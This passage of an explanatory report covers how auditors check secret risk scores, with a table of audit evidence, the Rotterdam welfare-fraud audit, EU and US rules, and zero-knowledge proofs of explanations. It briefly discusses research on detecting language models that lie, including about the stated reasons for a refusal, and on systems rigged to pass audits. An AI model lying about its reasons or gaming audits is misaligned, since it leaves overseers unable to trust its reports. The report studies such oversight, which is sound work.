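| A broad category, such as "unfamiliar device" | A factual mistake within that category | The weights, the threshold and any reason outside the category |
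| Delayed disclosure | The full reasons, once the danger has passed | The harm done in the meantime |
| A representative with security clearance | The secret evidence and the logic, through the representative | Mistakes that only the affected person would recognise |
| Full disclosure to a court alone | The general allegation, with evidence of their own | The secret evidence itself |

A category is useful if it is narrow enough for an innocent person to find a mistake in the record. Someone could do this with "unfamiliar device", which gives a thief little help, but not with "something unusual".

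Delaying an explanation makes sense when the danger of giving it is temporary. Once the engineer has changed her password, her employer can safely tell her that the hour and the device counted against her, and the wait until morning may matter little. But a driver who waits three months for the reasons has lost three months' income. Delay also makes an explanation less useful to attackers, because retraining the model can make old advice useless to a thief, just as it does to an honest borrower. An organisation that delays has to keep the evidence, however. Microsoft removes low-level risk detections from its service after six months, so an employer that plans to explain later should save a copy.

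A cleared representative can find faults that the affected person couldn't find even with full disclosure. For example, with an expert's help, the representative of the engineer's foreign-born colleague could have the employer rerun the score with a different birthplace and discover the extra 30 points. But the representative may not discuss the secrets with the client. If the evidence against a traveller is that he stayed at a particular address, the representative can question the source's reliability but can't ask the traveller whether he was ever there.

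Showing everything to a judge alone is the best way to protect secrets, but it gives the affected person the least protection. A judge can notice that the evidence is weak or that the organisation has broken its own rules, and can appoint an expert to examine a model, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. But the judge hears only one side's account of the secret material. The man who went to Yemen could have explained why he went, but he couldn't have corrected a wrong date or a mistaken identity in a file he had never seen.

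## What an auditor needs to check a risk score

A judge or regulator who can see a secret score still has to know what to ask for. "Is it fair?" is too vague to test, but an audit can answer five narrower questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | How the auditor tests it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor reproduce this decision? | Rerun the recorded request and compare the score and the result | The model version used at the time, or query access to it; a log of the inputs, score and threshold |
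| Were the inputs right? | Compare them with records that the scoring system didn't create | The input log; device inventories, work rotas, the affected person's own documents |
| Does the score predict what it claims to? | Compare many people's scores with what happened later | Outcome data; the training data and its labels |
| Whom does it wrongly refuse? | Count mistaken refusals in each group | Outcomes for refused people as well as approved ones; group membership; records of overrides |
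| Was the stated reason the operative one? | Recalculate the explanation, then change the stated feature and see whether the decision changes | Query access to the same version, plus the explanation method and baseline; full model access to look for reasons that nobody stated |

An auditor needs records of overrides because reviewers sometimes overrule the model. Suppose reviewers let in 40 of every 100 refused day workers but only 10 of every 100 refused night workers. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this difference.

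Few auditors can get everything in the table. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own staff may have full access, while outside researchers often have to rely on queries. However, outside researchers sometimes see behaviour in real use that internal tests miss. An employer that buys its score from a supplier has partial access, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls grey-box access. The employer holds the logs and settings but not the model's parameters or training data. Its auditors can check whether a device was really new and which threshold applied, but they need the supplier's help to rerun an old version of the model.

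### Is query access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model and observe its outputs. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the tester thinks of. Queries alone also don't let the tester distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of filters before or after it. A provider that knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to pass them, and explanation methods that rely on queries can mislead, as attacks on LIME and SHAP have demonstrated. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals, as well as "outside-the-box" access to its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

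Much of their argument concerns large AI models, where the main worry is a rare and dangerous output. The argument matters less for the engineer's three yes-or-no features, since eight queries cover every case. With 300 features, the auditor would have to choose which cases to query.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators and blogs as mathbabe, rejected the argument in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever has to fix it should find the faulty component. She uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, so she doesn't depend on invented inputs. She agrees that query-based explanations are unreliable, but says that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead.

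This dispute is partly about words, because a full record of past decisions gives an auditor much more than query access does. O'Neil's approach is suited to finding out whom a score wrongly refuses. It would not have helped CK, who was entitled to a true explanation of her own refusal whether or not Dun & Bradstreet's scores harmed any particular group.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum an auditor needs, with further access when the question requires it. They note that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor can't tell from either how the finished model behaves. Queries show this, and they are also cheap, expose fewer trade secrets and still work after the company changes its model. But they can't show what the developers intended. Cen and Alur go too far when they say query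 results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because that depends on the provider connecting the auditor to the live system and treating the auditor's queries like anyone else's.

Recent experiments suggest that the value of deeper access depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors on more than a thousand small classifiers and varied how much of each classifier the auditors could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, seeing inside the classifier cut the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor was large enough to use them.

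The other task was to catch a provider that answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no predictions rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, however many queries they had. Auditors who also saw the raw score and the internal layers averaged about 69 per cent. All these auditors had to judge answers that the provider reported, but an auditor who holds the model file can run the query and compare the result with the provider's answer.

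Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise when a language model was lying. Such detectors might one day help with models that write their own reasons. With full access and the most data, they ranked a lie above an honest reply 99 per cent of the time for the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 67 per cent for other kinds. They are therefore too unreliable to settle whether the reason a model gave for a particular refusal was a lie.

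Querying a model cannot reveal some kinds of tampering. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an auditor needs the training data and code to discover that a developer has edited a finished model to change one person's result.

Companies object that deeper access puts their trade secrets and other people's data at risk. Casper and colleagues reply that other fields have solved similar problems. An auditor can run tests through an interface that never releases the model's parameters, or work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts can bind the auditor to secrecy, as they do in financial auditing. On-site work costs more, and researchers are still working on remote interfaces that are both flexible and secure. But the model behind a typical access score is much smaller than a large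 language model, so an auditor could probably test it on one computer in the company's office.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of leading AI companies should also get meeting notes and decision logs to help answer questions about intent. Similar records could show whether an employer's staff knew that a stated reason was false.

### Auditing the engineer's refusal

Suppose a regulator's expert reviews the decision to deny the engineer access eight months later, after her employer has retrained the model. The expert needs the model version that ran that night, the three recorded inputs, the threshold of 60 and the device history stored at the time. To check the explanation, the expert also needs to know the method and baseline used to produce it.

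The expert reruns the request and gets 85, which matches the log. Comparing scores is a better check than comparing decisions. If the retrained model adds 20 points for the interaction instead of 30, her score is 75 and she is still refused. An expert who looked only at the decision wouldn't notice they had run the wrong version.

The next step is to check the inputs against other records. For example, the IT department's inventory might list the laptop as hers for the past year, and a software update might have changed the identifier the scoring system used to recognise it. If the device had been recorded as known, she would have scored 35 and got in. The refusal would then be a mistake even though the model worked as its designers intended, so no test of the model could have revealed it.

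The expert checks the stated reason by going back to the recorded inputs and changing one at a time. Either a known device or a usual hour would have reversed the refusal, but a normal data volume would not have. A notice that cited the data volume therefore gave the wrong reason, and one that cited only the new device left out the hour. The expert also recalculates any attribution she received, using the baseline specified in the employer's documents.

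The expert then looks for unstated reasons by comparing pairs of cases that differ in one detail, such as birthplace or job title. Testing one pair covers only the engineer's case, so the expert repeats the test for every request in the log and counts how many decisions change.

These tests should cover the whole system as well as the model. Suppose a separate rule blocks all contractors after the model computes the score. A contractor could have a low risk score of 35 and still be refused, and an expert who tested only the model would not find out why.

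If the employer insists on running the tests itself, the expert can include some cases whose true answers are already known, as Godinot and colleagues do. Employees who were refused access could supply some of these from their notices. With only a handful of such cases, the expert would probably miss an employer that had altered only a few answers.

Reproducing a result is harder with a language model because it can respond differently to the same file. The expert would have to submit the request many times, report how often the model refuses it, and compare those results with the original output. If the supplier has withdrawn the version of the model that was used, the expert has only the original output to examine.

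### What refused people would have done

To calculate an error rate, an auditor has to know which decisions were right. An employer that approves a request may later discover that a thief made it. If it refuses the request, it may never learn whether the person was honest. Similarly, a lender can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

Suppose the system refuses 300 requests. Investigators establish that 60 came from thieves and 90 from employees doing their jobs, and nobody looks into the other 150. Between 90 and 240 of the refusals were therefore mistaken, or 30 to 80 per cent. Counting only the resolved cases gives 60 per cent, but those cases may not be typical, because an honest employee is more likely than a thief to complain and get an investigation.

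The auditor can narrow the range by investigating refusals chosen at random. If 40 out of 100 were mistaken, the true share is probably between about 30 and 50 per cent. The auditor also needs to investigate some approvals at random, because a thief whom the system let in may have gone unnoticed. An organisation can also let through a small random share of the requests it would otherwise refuse and watch what happens. This is easier to justify for small card payments than for administrator access to a database.

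Comparisons between groups can go wrong for the same reason. If managers follow up day workers' refusals more carefully than other workers', day workers will have more confirmed mistakes even if the model treats everyone alike. The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur explain that its rules don't let auditors use inferred race or sex. The comparison therefore leaves out applicants who didn't state theirs.

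### The Rotterdam welfare score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their predicted risk of fraud and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an audit of the model in March 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the audit's methods in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

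Lighthouse Reports (2023) says that its reporters made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and that only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. Getting access took nearly two years. The city first sent the source code, a list of the inputs ranked by importance, and its own performance tests, then sent the model file after months of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds, and sent charts summarising it instead. The file behind the charts contained the actual records, without names, and the city said this disclosure should not have happened.

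The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The reporters counted a person as flagged if their score fell in the top tenth for the training data, and ran two kinds of test:

1. Compare how often the model flagged real groups in the data, such as parents and people without children.
2. Make two copies of the whole dataset that differ in one characteristic, for example with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and compare the scores.

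The second test applies the paired comparison from the engineer's audit to everyone. Its results often differed from those of the first. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall, but when the reporters changed everyone's data to show one child, the model flagged only 1.09 times the expected number. Most of the overrepresentation therefore came from other things parents tend to share, such as a past relationship.

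The simple comparison understated the effect of gender. Women's scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's in the real records, and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed. Other differences between men and women had offset part of this effect in the real records. In the paired test, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

Language mattered more. Recording everyone as speaking poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. The reporters also changed several characteristics together. The model flagged more than five times as many people when everyone was recorded as a migrant mother as when everyone was recorded as a single Dutch man.

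The training data revealed a fault that querying the model would not have. Age was the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, but the model had learned this pattern from only 52 people under 27. A representative sample as large as the full training set would have included about 880.

The reporters still couldn't establish whom the model wrongly flagged, because the city withheld the labels recording which people had broken the rules. They had only the totals, which showed that about half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21 per cent of the recipients the city had picked at random. The training data mixed random checks with tip-offs and campaigns aimed at particular groups, so it reflected where investigators had looked as much as who had committed fraud. The word "fraud" was itself doubtful, because the city told the reporters that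 the model covered a range of infractions, including failures to report a change in circumstances.

Some of the invented people were also unlikely, such as a person over 60 with a small child. The reporters repeated their tests on synthetic data built to resemble the real records and got mostly similar results. The city retrained the model every year, and the reporters had only the version from 2020 and 2021, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

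Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the WIRED story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but staff never ran it.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its input categories. This is convincing for the language inputs, which were an obvious stand-in for ethnicity. But a list of inputs doesn't reveal how large an effect is, and Amsterdam's Smart Check produced a nationality gap without using nationality at all.

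### What auditors can require

Rotterdam voluntarily gave the reporters most of the material they had, but a data protection authority can compel disclosure. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can carry out an audit, order a controller or processor to provide information, and obtain the personal data and other information it needs. Only the authority has these powers, so the engineer or her union would have to persuade it to use them. Even then, it couldn't obtain a log that the employer never kept.

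The AI Act is meant to prevent that problem by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically and come with technical documentation. The EU has postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A provider that follows a published standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Until the other standards appear, auditors and providers may well disagree about what an adequate log contains.

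In the United States, NIST (2025) finalised SP 800-63-4, its guidelines for checking people's identities online. The machine-learning rules are most detailed in summaries of the earlier draft, such as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Guidelines for Government Contractor Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*. The draft required an identity service to disclose its use of machine learning to those making access decisions based on its results. The service also had to tell organisations using its technology how it trained its models, what data it used, how often it updated them and how they performed in tests. The final guidelines apply their machine-learning requirements to every use of machine learning in an identity system. They also require organisations to assess how well their procedures for handling complaints and correcting mistakes work.

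An agency's auditor could use such documents to ask whether the supplier had tested its model on people like those the agency serves. The documents describe the model in general, so the auditor would still need a log to reproduce a particular refusal. Adoption of the new version of NIST SP 800-63 is under way. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, has published certification criteria for it.

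US federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, whereas meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them for harm and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to document these practices and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. Intelligence agencies and small pilot projects are exempt, and agencies can grant waivers.

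Compliance with the 3 April 2026 deadline was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Department of Homeland Security, whose work includes border checks, was among the agencies that had not published an update. The public inventories are a useful starting point for an outside auditor, but an entry listing an appeal process is not evidence that the process works.

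### Proofs that keep the model secret

An organisation can prove some things about a model without showing it to anyone. One tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, and the organisation can't later produce different ones that match it. If the engineer's employer had given an outside body a commitment on the day it deployed its model, the expert could have confirmed eight months later that the file hadn't changed.

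A zero-knowledge proof lets an organisation convince someone that it carried out a calculation correctly on secret numbers, without revealing them. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to check LIME explanations. The process works as follows:

1. The organisation publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. The model's general structure is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
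2. The customer submits a case and a random number. The system adds this to a random number that the organisation committed to earlier, and uses the sum to generate LIME's artificial cases. Neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The organisation returns the decision, the explanation, and a proof that it ran the committed model on the artificial cases and fitted LIME's formula correctly.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

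Proving every step of the fitting would be slow, so the organisation proves only that the result is close to the best possible. Let l(w) be the quantity that LIME minimises, w the formula it found and w\* the best one. The organisation supplies a number g that can't be higher than l(w\*), which gives

l(w) − l(w\*) ≤ l(w) − g ≤ ε

If l(w) and g differ by at most a small margin ε, the formula is within ε of the best. The customer's software can rely on this without repeating the search.

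With neural networks and 300 artificial cases per explanation, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and no more than about 0.12 seconds to check. A version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes per proof. At a minute and a half each, producing proofs for 1,000 refusals one after another would take 25 hours, so an organisation might produce them only for people who ask.

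The models were much smaller than many commercial ones. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' parameters to suit the proof software lowered their accuracy by about 1 per cent.

A valid proof would prevent the provider from deciding with one model and explaining another, as in the bouncer problem. It would not show that the committed model is fair. Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions, and that ruling this out would require a separate proof about the training. LIME's weaknesses would also remain, because a correctly computed formula can still fit the model badly.

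In access decisions, an auditor also needs to check the inputs. In ExpProof, the customer supplies the input, but the engineer's employer collects most of the facts about her request. If the employer's log wrongly lists her year-old laptop as new, a valid proof would show only that the committed model processed the wrong information correctly.
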